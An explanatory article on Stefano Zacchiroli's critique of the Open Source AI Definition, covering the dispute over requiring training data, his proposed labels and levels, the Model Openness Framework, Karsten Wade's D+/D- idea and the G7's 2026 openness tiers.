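# Stefano Zacchiroli's critique of the Open Source AI Definition

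## The Open Source AI Definition and Zacchiroli's part in it

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets criteria for which artificial intelligence systems count as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition for software and the list of licences that satisfy it, released version 1.0 in October 2024. The OSAID requires developers to release their code and trained model and to describe the training data, but not to release the data itself. Stefano Zacchiroli, a professor of computer science at Télécom Paris and a former director of the OSI, took part in the drafting as a volunteer. He argued unsuccessfully for requiring access to training data, but still endorsed the final definition.

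### Freedoms written for a program

Open source grew out of free software, which the GNU Project, a campaign to build an operating system under its users' control, defined in 1986. Zacchiroli (2025) starts from that definition in *Free/Open Source Software in the Era of AI Hype*, a talk he gave at Télécom Paris in March of that year. A program is free software if its users have four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, to study how it works and change it, to redistribute copies, and to improve it and release the improvements. In practice, authors grant these freedoms by publishing their code under a suitable licence. Zacchiroli considers software freedom political, arguing that whoever controls the code controls its users.

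The definition applies to a "program", a word Zacchiroli tells his audience will matter later. A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. Someone who has the source code and permission to use it can exercise all four freedoms and needs little else from the author. For this reason the Open Source Definition requires source code in the "preferred form" for modification, the form in which a programmer would change the program, so a distributor cannot provide deliberately scrambled code instead.

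AI products contain more than programs. Zacchiroli's talk divides an AI system into four components:

- The training data are the examples from which a model learns. They are data of various kinds, which pass through several stages of processing.
- The training pipeline prepares those examples and runs the training. It consists of software and data.
- The model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. They are data, in the form of large matrices.
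- The inference code runs the finished model on a user's input. It consists of software and data.

He warns that the list is considerably simplified and refers his audience to the Model Openness Framework (MOF), a 2024 scheme that grades model releases into three classes based on which components are open.

Programmers don't write a model's weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why the model behaves as it does, so it is unclear what the "preferred form" of an AI system would be. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer when the organisation took up the problem, and the new definition was meant to provide one.

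### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative's definition restates the four freedoms as the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a "system" instead of a program. It splits the old freedom to study and change a program into two and combines the two old freedoms to pass on copies and improvements into one, but the content hardly changes. The definition's practical demands come from making access to the preferred form for modification a precondition of the freedoms. That form must include code, parameters and information about the data.

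The code must be complete and released under an OSI-approved licence. It covers both training and running the system, including the programs that processed and filtered the data, the training settings, the tests and the model's architecture. This is stricter than the rule for ordinary software, which does not require an author to supply the compiler. The OSI's reason is that compilers follow common standards and training code does not, so another developer could not replace the training code with their own.

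The parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings, must come under "OSI-approved terms". The word "terms", which is looser than "licence", aroused suspicion at Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. In a mailing-list thread about the definition, Jonathan Carter (2024) argued that Meta could keep charging companies above a certain number of users for its Llama models and still comply, because the OSAID lacks the explicit rule on free redistribution that the Open Source Definition has for software. Zacchiroli (2024), in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, disagreed. As he remembered it, early drafts had required an approved licence for the weights too, until lawyers pointed out that a matrix of numbers may fall outside copyright, in which case there would be nothing to license. He wrote that the intent was for the weights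 to carry the four freedoms under whatever legal regime applied to them, though he granted that the text could be clearer. The OSI supports his reading in its published answers, where it says that it will approve only terms that assure all four freedoms. A reader in LWN's *Comments on "OSI board AMA at All Things Open"* (2024) complained that the definition does not specify which terms these are, a narrower objection that is harder to dismiss.

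The definition requires developers to publish "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This must include a complete description of all the data, including data that can't be shared, covering where they came from, what they contain, and how the developers obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. Developers must also list all publicly available data and all data that third parties can supply, including for a fee, and say where to get them. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, draft 0.0.8 had the skilled person recreate such a system "using the same or similar data". Version 1.0 drops that phrase and doesn't specify which data this person would use.

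The requirements are the same whether a developer releases a whole system, a model or only weights. Weights published without the training code and data information do not qualify, however permissive their licence is.

In its published answers, the OSI divides training data into four classes by their legal constraints. The rule on data is based on this division, and the OSI accepts all four classes in an open source system.

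| Class | What others can do with the data | Example | What the OSI asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, preserve, modify and reshare them | The text of Wikipedia | Share the data |
| Public | Inspect them for as long as they remain available | Web pages that anyone may read but not republish | Say in full where to obtain them |
| Obtainable | Get them from a third party, possibly for a fee | A newspaper archive sold to subscribers | Say in full where to obtain them |
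| Unshareable | Read only a description of them | Patients' medical records | Describe them in detail |

Zacchiroli calls the last class "private data". In the OSI's example, the description of such data should be good enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' data. Public data can become unavailable when links break or sites close, and the OSI relies on the data information to make up for the loss.

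According to the published answers, developers must share open data, and the preferred form includes all legally shareable training data. The definition requires only a list of publicly available data and directions for finding them. Zacchiroli goes by the definition in his talk, saying that it does not guarantee open data because a compliant system may rely on datasets that are unavailable to the public or under restrictive licences.

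### Zacchiroli and the drafting process

Zacchiroli had ties to several of the institutions with a stake in the question. According to the biography on Software Freedom Conservancy's *Speaker* page, he has been a Debian developer since 2001, led the project from 2010 to 2013, and later served on the OSI's board. The Debian connection matters because the Open Source Definition descends from the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), which Debian uses to decide what is free enough for its main archive. He also co-founded Software Heritage, the largest public archive of source code. Many developers want to train models on its contents, so he has also dealt with the problem of training data as a supplier. In the March 2025 talk, he discusses one model trained on code from the archive, StarCoder2, and its dataset, The Stack v2, and finds both "not completely satisfying". The model came with restrictions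 on use, and the dataset included public code with no explicit licence.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions, from which it concluded that the traditional approach to software licensing could not cover AI systems. The OSI says that in early 2023 it proposed a slow consultation, modelled on the drafting of version 3 of the GNU General Public License and ending in 2025. Its partners thought this too long. They feared that "open source AI" would lose any definite meaning in the meantime, or that European regulators would define it first. The board then set a deadline of October 2024. It also required that the definition have support from people who build, deploy, use and are subject to AI, and that some existing systems meet it.

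In his talk, Zacchiroli describes what followed as a "co-design process" of about two years. Co-design means that the people affected by a decision help to make it. The OSI says the public part began in October 2023, after more than a year of preliminary research. That autumn, participants at workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa adapted the wording of the four freedoms, with little of the conflict that came later.

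In February 2024 volunteers formed four groups to examine BLOOM, OpenCV, Llama 2 and Pythia, one system per group. They took a list of components from an early version of the MOF and voted on which ones a person needs in order to use, study, modify and share the system. Zacchiroli was one of eight people in the Llama 2 group, two of whom worked for Meta. When the OSI added up the votes of all four groups, training code, inference code, architecture and parameters ranked as "required", the code for preparing data as "likely required", and training datasets one step lower, as "maybe required". The OSI set its cutoff just above training datasets, and has since described that choice as arbitrary, a way of producing a hypothesis to test.

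The test ran from May to July 2024. The OSI wanted to know whether a definition that did not require datasets would still admit Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, while excluding Llama, Grok and Phi. Volunteers set out to review 13 systems, and Zacchiroli was one of the four reviewers of Llama 2. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. These were the results the OSI had hoped for, but they are weak support for leaving datasets out of the requirements. Most of the volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the documentation. A definition can also sort familiar models correctly without ensuring that users of the approved ones get everything they need to change them.

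The OSI called its position on training data "the most contentious outcome" of the process. On 10 and 11 October 2024 it brought 18 specialists from 15 countries, including Zacchiroli, to a workshop in Paris on how to design, license and regulate training datasets. The discussions fed into a white paper that Tarkowski (2025) presented the following January in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*. The white paper recommends looking beyond fully open data to other forms of sharing, such as data trusts and cooperatives, in which a steward manages access on behalf of others. The OSI treated the paper as a complement to the definition and released version 1.0 without waiting for it, on 28 October 2024. Zacchiroli is listed as an individual endorser of that version, and in his talk he discloses that he took part in the process "as an independent academic".

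He gave his views on the definition in the March 2025 talk, in November 2024 comments on LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, and in posts to Debian's mailing lists. He described his proposals for separate labels or levels in an LWN comment under his user name, zack (2024). Its title, *Open Source AI is open-washing by any way of looking at it*, comes from the comment he was answering and does not express his own view.

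In 2025 Debian debated a related question, whether to accept AI models that come without their training data. In January Zacchiroli (2025) urged the project to settle its position formally, because many people mistook an existing AI policy for an official one. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have done so by declaring that such models fail the DFSG. Mo Zhou, who had sat with Zacchiroli in the Llama 2 group, proposed the resolution and later withdrew it. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, posted during the debate that May, Zacchiroli (2025) considered what Debian's maintainers and users would lose if the project excluded these models. A week later, in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Zacchiroli (2025) discussed what a person can change only with the full dataset, and what Debian should do if data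 hosted elsewhere disappeared.

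## Why he wanted training data to be required

The day after the OSI released version 1.0, Zacchiroli told Debian's developers that he had "fought (and lost)" to make access to training data mandatory, in a message that Carter quoted in his reply. He gave his reasons piecemeal, in his talk and his posts. Together they make an argument in four steps:

1. An open source work must come in the preferred form for modification.
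2. For a trained model, that form includes the training data.
3. Under version 1.0 of the OSAID, a system can qualify even if nobody else can get its training data.
4. The OSI therefore gives the name "open source" to systems that users cannot fully study or change.

The OSI agrees with the first step and builds its own definition on it. Zacchiroli pointed out to Debian in May 2025 that the phrase "preferred form" comes from the GNU General Public License. The DFSG use only the term "source code". He is attached to the stronger phrase and believes Debian follows it. For example, Debian requires the readable version of any "minified" JavaScript, which a tool has made compact but hard to read.

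Zacchiroli was also not sure that Debian always checks for the preferred form of PDFs and images, which designers often make in Adobe's programs. Users can still edit these files with free software, just as people can change a model's weights without the material the weights came from. His example therefore gives some support to those who would accept weights alone.

### Training data as source code

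The second step is disputed. Zacchiroli (2025), in *A Different Take on AI*, wrote in passing, while discussing what Debian could distribute, that the preferred form of a large language model (LLM), a model that generates text, "includes the dataset". Participants in *Training data access*, a thread on the OSI's forum from early 2024, argued the point at more length. One linked it to two of the four freedoms, the freedoms to study and to modify a system. They argued that people cannot analyse a system's biases efficiently unless they can read the original data, and can make far fewer changes unless they can also redistribute it. Another participant imagined a company training a language model on text that disparages a competitor, and asked how anyone could investigate the model without seeing that text.

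In another post in *Training data access*, a participant compared a model without its training data to a compiled program released under an open licence without source code, as a file in ELF, the usual format for Linux executables. The licence permits every change, but the recipient lacks what a programmer needs to make one. The participant said the comparison applies if training data are part of the preferred form, and left that open to debate. The comparison illustrates the second step but cannot prove it.

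The two cases have a similar structure. Pappacoda (2025), in *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet*, explained to free software developers that a compiler turns source code into a program, much as a neural network turns training data into a model. Someone who receives only the program or the model can't rebuild it or see the choices that went into it. Russ Allbery (2025), a Debian developer, gave this as his main reason for refusing to call weights source code. He wrote in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* that he could not analyse weights to learn how a model's makers had built it or labelled its data.

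The comparison with a compiled program is imperfect because a model is easier to modify. Developers can fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of new examples, using only the weights and those examples. Someone with only a compiled program has to alter machine instructions by hand, which is rarely practical. A forum participant who opposed a data requirement added that source code describes a program completely, while a complex model remains largely obscure even to people who have its training data. Bradley Kühn, policy fellow at Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, is one of the definition's harshest critics, but he conceded part of this in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024). He considers a model, which compresses its data into a table of numbers and loses much of the data in the process, philosophically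 "much more complicated" than a binary and its source.

A system that meets the OSAID also comes with its training code and a description of its data, so its users have more than someone who has only a program's binary. A commenter on LWN objected that nobody would call a program open source if it came with a description of its source code and directions for buying that code.

### How people change models

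Sam Hartman, a Debian developer who works on removing bias from models, thinks that training data are usually the wrong thing to ask for. In *A Different Take on AI* (2025), he argued that the preferred form for modifying a model is often the model itself. Developers choose a large "base" model that performs well, fine-tune it on their own examples, and switch when a better one appears. His example was DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics, which was made by training an existing model further on text selected from Common Crawl, an enormous archive of web pages. Hartman doubted that he could find the cause of a bias even in the selected text, and thought that only well-funded organisations could repeat the selection. He would require the data used for fine-tuning, which volunteers can handle, but accept a description of the data behind the base model.

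In the forum thread, Stefano Maffulli, who led the OSI at the time, reported a conversation that supports the same conclusion. A developer had told him "we need the data", but on further questioning turned out not to need the original datasets to modify Llama 2 or Whisper, a speech recognition model. He wanted more good data to train his own systems. This is one anecdote, but it is consistent with the votes of the OSI's working groups, which ranked datasets below code and weights.

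Hartman and Maffulli describe what most people do with models, but Allbery's reply concerns changes that fine-tuning may not achieve. Someone who controls a small part of a model's training data can implant a back door, a hidden response to particular prompts. A company could use the same method to make a model praise its products. Allbery wrote that free software has always allowed authors to include advertising, provided that others can take it out. People who have the training data can at least search for the offending examples and, for smaller models, retrain without them, instead of having to reverse-engineer the weights. However, Hartman thinks that someone could hide a bias in a large dataset well enough to defeat a search.

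Researchers can also use the original data to find out whether a new training method works better than an old one. To do this, they need to train with both methods on the same examples. If the training data also differed, a test set could show that one model outperforms another, but not that the method was the reason.

The cost of retraining is a weaker objection for models other than large language models. Zacchiroli gave the example of GNU Backgammon in *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?* (2025). Debian distributes the game with a neural network of less than one megabyte. Its training data take up about 80 megabytes, and both the data and the training code are online. He has urged Debian to concentrate on models of manageable size, including classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and whose biases people could realistically analyse.

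In the same message he acknowledged a limit to what requiring training data would achieve. If nobody can afford to retrain a model, nobody can confirm that it was trained on the published data. He compared this to the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool, in which an attacker inserted a back door through release files that differed from the public source code.

Zacchiroli later qualified the second step. In his May 2025 message on the wording of the DFSG, he suggested that models may be the first works with several "source codes", because some users prefer to fine-tune the weights and others prefer to retrain from the data, depending on what they want to change. The data are then one preferred form among several, so his argument must also assume that open source has to protect every kind of modification people may want to make, including the uncommon ones. Sam Johnston defended that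 assumption in *A Different Take on AI* (2025). He argued that a vendor doesn't get to decide what counts as an improvement, and that the data must be included because some people will want to use them. Hartman answered that Debian doesn't work that way, and that he would look at what a program's developers actually do when they modify a model.

The disagreement is about whose modifications the definition should take into account. This question rarely comes up with software, because nearly everyone who changes a program starts from the same source code.

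### Data that developers cannot share

The OSI does not deny the third step, but its slides for a *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025) repeat the stricter reading from its published answers, which requires the training dataset itself "when legally possible". On that reading, a developer can't withhold data merely to keep an advantage over competitors, and the dispute is only about data the developer has no right to share.

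For those data the Open Source Initiative based its defence on copyright and privacy law, using three cases:

- The Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. It appears to be legal to share in Japan, and its status in the European Union is unclear.
- Dolma, the dataset behind the OLMo models, has a permissive licence but appears to carry the same legal risks as The Pile.
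- Federated learning trains a model on data that stay on separate devices or in separate institutions, so nobody ever assembles a dataset to release.

The OSI asked whether a model would be open source only in Japan if the definition required datasets, whether it would stop being open source when its dataset went offline, and what would then happen to the applications built on it. The OSI also thought developers were penalized for being honest about their data. It suspects that proprietary developers used much the same data, but this is harder and more expensive to prove because they disclose less.

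A participant in the forum thread added the example of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It lets anyone copy works for data mining unless the owner objects, but they can keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. A developer who relies on this exception may have no lawful way to keep the dataset, let alone publish it.

These cases show that a data requirement would exclude some developers through no fault of their own, but not that users can study and change the systems those developers build. The OSI relies on data information for that, yet a model trained on similar data is a different model, even if it is useful. Someone looking for a back door in the original will not find it by examining other data.

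During the drafting, it was unclear how well descriptions of the training data would work even for rebuilding a system. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition – Weekly update June 24*, one forum user asked how anyone could judge a description without recreating the system. Maffulli said students at Carnegie Mellon University would test whether a description was enough.

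The OSI has also been inconsistent about whether data belong to the preferred form at all. *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* described the OSI's data rules as extra requirements "beyond the preferred form". The OSI's later position, that the form includes the data only if developers can legally share them, is hard to defend. What a person needs to change a model doesn't depend on whether someone else can legally supply it. If shareable data are part of the preferred form, unshareable data should be too, and the OSI is then making an exception to its principle for practical reasons.

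Richard Fontana, an open source lawyer and former OSI board member, stated the practical objections most bluntly in *Training data access*. He had no settled view on the principle, but he expected that if "open" data had the meaning open source developers normally give the word, few models would qualify beyond "toy examples" and research models of limited use. He believed that nobody could train a competitive language model from scratch entirely on freely licensed material, and asked to be corrected if he was wrong. He also argued that open source has always relied on limits to copyright, such as fair use in the United States, and saw no reason why AI developers should give them up. Another participant feared that open source AI might become "a null set", and argued that the four freedoms had never included a right to reproduce the build.

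Fontana's objection is strongest against a rule that all training data carry a free licence. Zacchiroli had argued for a weaker requirement, that the data be accessible. OLMo was released while the thread was under way, with a dataset of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a language model of some size could meet that requirement. But access alone is less useful than a free licence because, as one participant pointed out, users who may read the data but not train on them gain little ability to modify the model.

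The general reply to these objections is that a definition should follow from the freedoms, even if it excludes some systems. A participant in *Training data access* wrote that open source AI may be "not a good fit" for some uses, and that the drafters should not design the definition around those uses. Developers could still build and release such systems under another name. Kühn blamed the lack of a data requirement on the OSI's decision that some existing systems had to qualify, which in his view favoured the companies that had moved first.

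The OSI replied to demands of this kind that free software has a long history of compromise, including the GNU Project's exceptions for proprietary system libraries. The counterargument from first principles is consistent, but it has a drawback if governments or other institutions favour whatever carries the open source label. Zacchiroli takes that drawback seriously, and his talk includes a thought experiment about a life-saving system that a stricter definition would exclude.

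### The statement on programming assistants

Zacchiroli has endorsed a demand for open training data that goes further than the one he made to the OSI. Software Freedom Conservancy's *New Committee Will Investigate Copyleft Implications of AI-Assisted Programming* (2022) named him as one of ten founding members of a committee on AI tools that write code. The charity set up the committee in response to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant trained on a large body of free software. The committee's joint statement appeared in Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), three days before the OSI released version 1.0 of the definition.

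The statement describes an ideal assistant for programmers. Its makers would identify all the training data and publish them online under a free software licence. They would release the code, the weights and other technical information needed to create the system on the same terms. The assistant would help users add the right licence notices, because language models sometimes repeat training text word for word. People would use it only to write free software. A licence that required this would violate the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so the statement could not serve as a definition of open source even if developers could meet it. The committee itself called the statement neither "prescriptive nor definitional".

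In November 2024 a commenter on LWN praised the Conservancy for a clearer vision than the OSI's. Zacchiroli disclosed that he had co-written the statement and said he was very close to the Conservancy's position. He then quoted Kühn, who regards public, freely licensed training data as the ideal preferred form but does not know whether it is the only way to respect users' rights, and expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. Zacchiroli called him "spot on" and warned against treating every definition that requires data as good and all others as bad.

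He also advised Software Freedom Conservancy on its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, published in 2026. The *Recommendations* describe the 2024 statement as a thought experiment and say that no existing system meets it. In the meantime, the charity accepts the use of proprietary assistants as a strategic compromise where they can greatly speed up work on free software.

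## Two labels or four levels: the alternatives he proposed

Once it was clear that the OSI would not require access to training data, Zacchiroli pressed for a definition that would at least let users see which systems provided that access. Commenting on LWN as "zack" on 5 November 2024, he named two ways of doing this and regretted "having lost that battle too".

One alternative was to use two terms, such as "open weight" and "open source". That September, he had said on the OSI's forum that he had always wanted to reserve the OSI's label for systems with open training data. A developer who published all the code and an excellent description of closed data would have to call the result "open weight".

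His other proposal was to keep a single name and add a level from 1 to 4, depending on whether the training data were open, public, obtainable or private. The order of his list suggests that level 1 would mean open data and level 4 private data. He did not say how to grade a model trained on a mixture of these types. Presumably the least available data would determine the level, since one missing part would prevent an exact rebuild.

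The two-term scheme gives up very little of his original demand, because a system without open data would still lose the name "open source". The levels give up much more, because every system that meets the OSAID would keep the name and its developer would only have to state how available the data are. But the levels are also more informative. "Open weight" would cover both a hospital's carefully documented model and a bare file of weights, whereas the bare file would not qualify for any level.

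Two days before the OSI released version 1.0, LWN editor jzb (2024) made a similar suggestion in *Why not two licences?*, proposing one name for systems that provide everything but the data and another for the "gold standard" that includes open data.

### Applying the schemes to real models

The table applies both schemes to five real models and an imagined medical one, on the assumption that even an "open weight" model must come with the four freedoms.

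| Release | Training data | Terms for the weights | Two terms | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Released under an open licence | Free | "Open source" | 1 |
| Pythia | Public at first, later taken offline | Free | "Open weight" | 2 at release, unclear since |
| StarCoder2 | Public code, some of it without a licence | Restrictions on use | Neither | None, but 2 under a free licence |
| Llama | Withheld | Restrictions on very large companies | Neither | None |
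| A medical model | Patients' records | Free | "Open weight" | 4 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Not part of an open-weight release | Unclear from the label | "Open weight", if the terms are free | None without training code and data information |

A strict grader might put OLMo at level 2 instead of the top level. Dick Blankvoort, a researcher at the European Open Source AI Index, warns that many openly licensed datasets still contain copyrighted material, and in *Assessing data transparency* (2026) he advises against taking a dataset's licence at face value. Pythia's level would have changed when its dataset went offline, although the model itself stayed the same.

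The licence and the training data are separate tests, and StarCoder2 fails only the first. Anyone can look up the code it learned from, but its RAIL licence forbids certain uses, such as spreading false information to harm people. The medical model fails the data test because people can never see the records, although they may use the weights for anything. The Open Source Initiative concluded from its validation that StarCoder2 would pass under a different licence. Llama 2 would have needed more than a new licence because it also lacked required components. In his talk, Zacchiroli quoted the clause in Llama's licence that requires a company to ask Meta for permission if its products have more than 700 million monthly users.

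Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a recent example of a powerful model that could not be graded on his levels. OpenUK's *AI Openness*, a report from July 2026, calls it an open-weight model that challenges the best frontier models, but the label "open-weight" doesn't show whether it passes either test. Zacchiroli complained in 2025 that many self-declared "open" models consist only of weights under a non-free licence. He said releases of complete training pipelines were rare but growing, and releases of complete datasets were very rare.

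StarCoder2 is also an example of what Software Heritage, the archive Zacchiroli co-founded, wants from people who train models on its contents. He said the archive had taken "a principled approach" to choosing its partners. Its data are publicly available by default, so the next big requirement is identifiability, meaning that others must be able to tell exactly which files went into a model. The archive gives each item an identifier computed from its contents, so a developer can publish a list of identifiers instead of a copy of the dataset. Anyone with that list can retrieve the same files, study them and train on them again. However, a file that has no licence still lacks one after it is given an identifier. The Stack v1, the predecessor of StarCoder2's dataset, had avoided that problem by including only permissively licensed code.

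### The Model Openness Framework

Zacchiroli's talk presents "degrees of freedoms" as a "noteworthy alternative" to a single definition, and notes that the OSI decided against it. His example is the MOF. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) rates models on both completeness, meaning how many of their components are available, and openness, meaning the terms on which people can use them. Slides from the Generative AI Commons, a group that promotes the framework, describe the three classes by what people can do with a release:

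- Class III, "Open Model", is the lowest. People can fine-tune the model and build products with it.
- Class II, "Open Tooling Model", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data. People can understand the training process and check benchmark claims.
- Class I, "Open Science Model", adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and intermediate versions of the weights. People can audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model.

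Zacchiroli's levels would grade only the data, while the MOF grades the whole release. The MOF includes datasets only in Class I, so it does not distinguish between public, obtainable and private data. A developer who shares no data gets no further than Class II, whether they can't share it or prefer not to.

The OSI could not have adopted these classes as levels of its definition without changing the classes or the definition. The OSAID requires the code used to prepare the data, which the MOF requires only for Class I. The OSI's checklist treats evaluation data as optional, but Class II requires them, so a system could meet the OSAID without qualifying for Class II.

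### Karsten Wade's "D+" and "D-"

The proposal closest to Zacchiroli's came from Karsten Wade, who had reviewed Grok during the OSI's validation. His *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* (Wade, 2024), from September 2024, suggested two designations under the OSI's label, "D+" for systems with open data and "D-" for systems without. A developer could claim "D-" only if everything else was open and they could not reasonably release the dataset for reasons outside their control. A company that had the right to share its data but chose not to would get neither designation. Unlike Zacchiroli's levels, Wade's scheme takes account of why the data are missing.

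This requires someone to judge the developer's reasons. Wade proposed that developers certify them, much as contributors to free software certify that they have the right to submit their code. They would complete and publish a checklist, and would lose the licence if any of it proved false. Other participants found several weaknesses:

- A company could present a commercial motive as an ethical one.
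- A developer could publish a clean dataset that was not the one used for training.
- If a whistleblower exposed such a substitution, the legal status of every system built on the model might suddenly change.

Zacchiroli replied that he still preferred to reserve the label for systems with open data, but that this did not seem "politically viable" for the OSI. He thought Wade's version would improve on the draft because it gave developers an incentive, since users could criticise a company for publishing a "D-" system and the company could take credit for moving up to "D+". He shared the doubts about verification but pointed out that the Open Source Definition had always contained conditions that nobody could fully verify.

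Wade later withdrew the proposal. He had come to think that companies would drop the "D-" and advertise "Open Source AI", and that the OSI had no trademark it could use to stop them. He also expected that companies with legal worries about their data would not explain them in public. An exception meant for the 0.1% with good reasons would also be available to the other 99.9%, who would just ask users to trust them. He concluded that makers of medical models should be content to describe their code as open source and their weights as open. By October he was proposing something stricter. According to a post in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, he wanted to accept only open and public data, which would have drawn the line between Zacchiroli's levels 2 and 3.

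### Should a definition have grades?

The OSI refuses grades mainly because of its experience with software. In a forum thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a participant defending the OSI's position wrote that companies had argued for 26 years that openness comes in degrees. They did so because the name "open source" is valuable. Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative in the early 2000s was one example. The EU's AI Act gives companies another motive because it exempts open source AI from some obligations. The participant concluded that a system either gives people control over the technology or doesn't, and that systems that come close should fail along with the rest.

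Maffulli took the same view in Amsterdam in August 2025. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), he described open source as a "binary gate threshold". Linux and BSD have different kinds of licence, but both qualify as open source.

This is a good argument against using the MOF as a definition, because the MOF gives a class to releases that fail the OSAID. It is much weaker against Zacchiroli's levels, which a system could receive only after passing. Maffulli's example supports the levels, since developers who know that Linux and BSD are both open source still need to know which licence applies. Wade's worry that companies would leave out the level is more serious. But under version 1.0 the same systems are called open source with no level, so users would lose nothing if some companies left it out. A public body could also ask for the level when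 it buys a system.

Many critics of the OSAID opposed grades for the opposite reason. They thought the lower grades would dilute the name. A participant in the thread on Wade's proposal wrote that the OSI had never made such distinctions for software and that AI was "NOT the place to start experimenting" with names. Another critic, in *We heard you*, welcomed the detail of Wade's proposal but thought "D+" should ideally be the only option.

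The best reply to these critics is that the OSI had already decided to give the name to systems without open data, so a grade could not dilute the name further. Users would also learn something from the grade that they could not learn from the name alone. This reply is less persuasive to anyone who still hopes to reverse the decision, because an official lower grade could make the compromise permanent.

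### Grades since 2025

Nine months after Maffulli's talk, the OSI helped governments write a graded scheme. The G7's digital ministers approved a *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* in Paris on 29 May 2026. It is not binding, and it states that the openness of an AI "is not binary". The Open Source Initiative (2026) says that its staff spent three months helping to draft and negotiate the text, which has four tiers:

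- "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the weights, all the code and the full training data, under an open source licence.
- "Open Source AI" may leave out data that are legally or technically impossible to share, if the developer describes them.
- "Open Weights AI" includes the weights and the code to run them, under an open source licence.
- "Weights Available AI" includes the same components, but the licence restricts their use.

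The top two tiers of the G7's scheme closely resemble Wade's "D+" and "D-". Zacchiroli would have reserved the name "open source" for the top one. Systems at his levels 2 to 4 would reach the second tier only if their missing data were legally or technically impossible to share. His levels don't depend on why data is missing, so a system whose developer withheld data by choice could still qualify for one, but the G7's scheme would class it as "Open Weights AI". The scheme also only partly separates licences from data. StarCoder2 would be in the bottom tier with Llama because of its licence, even though its makers disclosed far more about its data than Llama's did.

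The dispute over data currently makes no difference for the most popular models. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk applied the tiers to 40 models that were not fully closed. It put half of them in "Open Weights AI", half in "Weights Available AI" and none in the top two tiers. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because it did not consider them competitive, so the result describes only the leading models.

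Zacchiroli's favourite project for assessing models, the European Open Source AI Index, is more finely graded than any of these schemes. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the index, which scores models on 14 dimensions, including data, weights, code, documentation and licences. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), describe openness as a matter of degree and compare it to press freedom, which also has several components. Even so, they apply a threshold for the name "open source", writing that only one of two models whose developers call them open source actually is.

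In August 2026 the index listed YuLan-Mini, Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo at the top and Pythia in eighth place, with Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 far below. BLOOMZ is built on BLOOM, which the OSI said would need a different licence to pass the OSAID. A model can therefore score high overall even if its licence fails the OSAID.

The index also treats data differently from Zacchiroli's levels. It scores the base model's training data separately from the fine-tuning data, because developers often publish only the fine-tuning data. According to Blankvoort, it accepts any one of four kinds of disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture of data, the filtering method or the full dataset. A developer can therefore satisfy this criterion by publishing only a list of sources, whereas the OSAID would require a much fuller description and Zacchiroli wanted access to the data itself.

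## Where he accepts closed data, and why he defends the definition

Zacchiroli wanted the OSI to reserve its label for systems with open training data, but he doesn't regard every use of closed data as a wrong. In his March 2025 talk, Zacchiroli gives the main argument for the OSI's choice. People want some AI systems to be as open as possible even though the makers can never release the data, because the data are health or tax records, for example. He then tests the case for a stricter rule with a thought experiment:

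1. The OSI adopts a stricter definition, under which every dataset must be open data.
2. A country allows only free and open source software in its public sector.
3. The country therefore allows only AI systems that meet the OSI's definition.
4. Somebody builds a system that reliably saves lives, but trains it on data that are not open.
5. The country's public sector cannot use the system.

He approves of both of the country's rules, writing "good!" beside each. He concludes that the example is "no proof" against a stricter definition, "just evidence that there are difficult ethical choices to be made".

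### Using a system without calling it open source

The strongest reply is that a government can use a system without calling it open source. On LWN in November 2024, a commenter called lmb accepted that systems trained on closed medical or personal data can serve vital functions, and suggested that officially appointed inspectors might be the only people to see the data. But lmb did not think such systems needed to be called open source, writing that "not everything can be open, and that's fine". As a fallback, lmb would have let them use the term only if regulations exempted their data from release and independent reviewers could examine them.

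lmb cited the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the non-profit that maintains the free software definition. The FSF had published a preliminary statement on machine learning on 22 October 2024, according to the FSF's *Free Software Supporter* (2024). In the passages quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*, the FSF refuses to call an application free unless all its training data respect the four freedoms. It accepts that developers may have "valid moral reasons" to withhold data such as medical records. It would still call the result nonfree, but using it "could be ethically excusable" if it does a specialised job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. The FSF adds two conditions. The software in the application must be free, and users must get the application in a form that lets them train it further, retrain it from scratch, or both.

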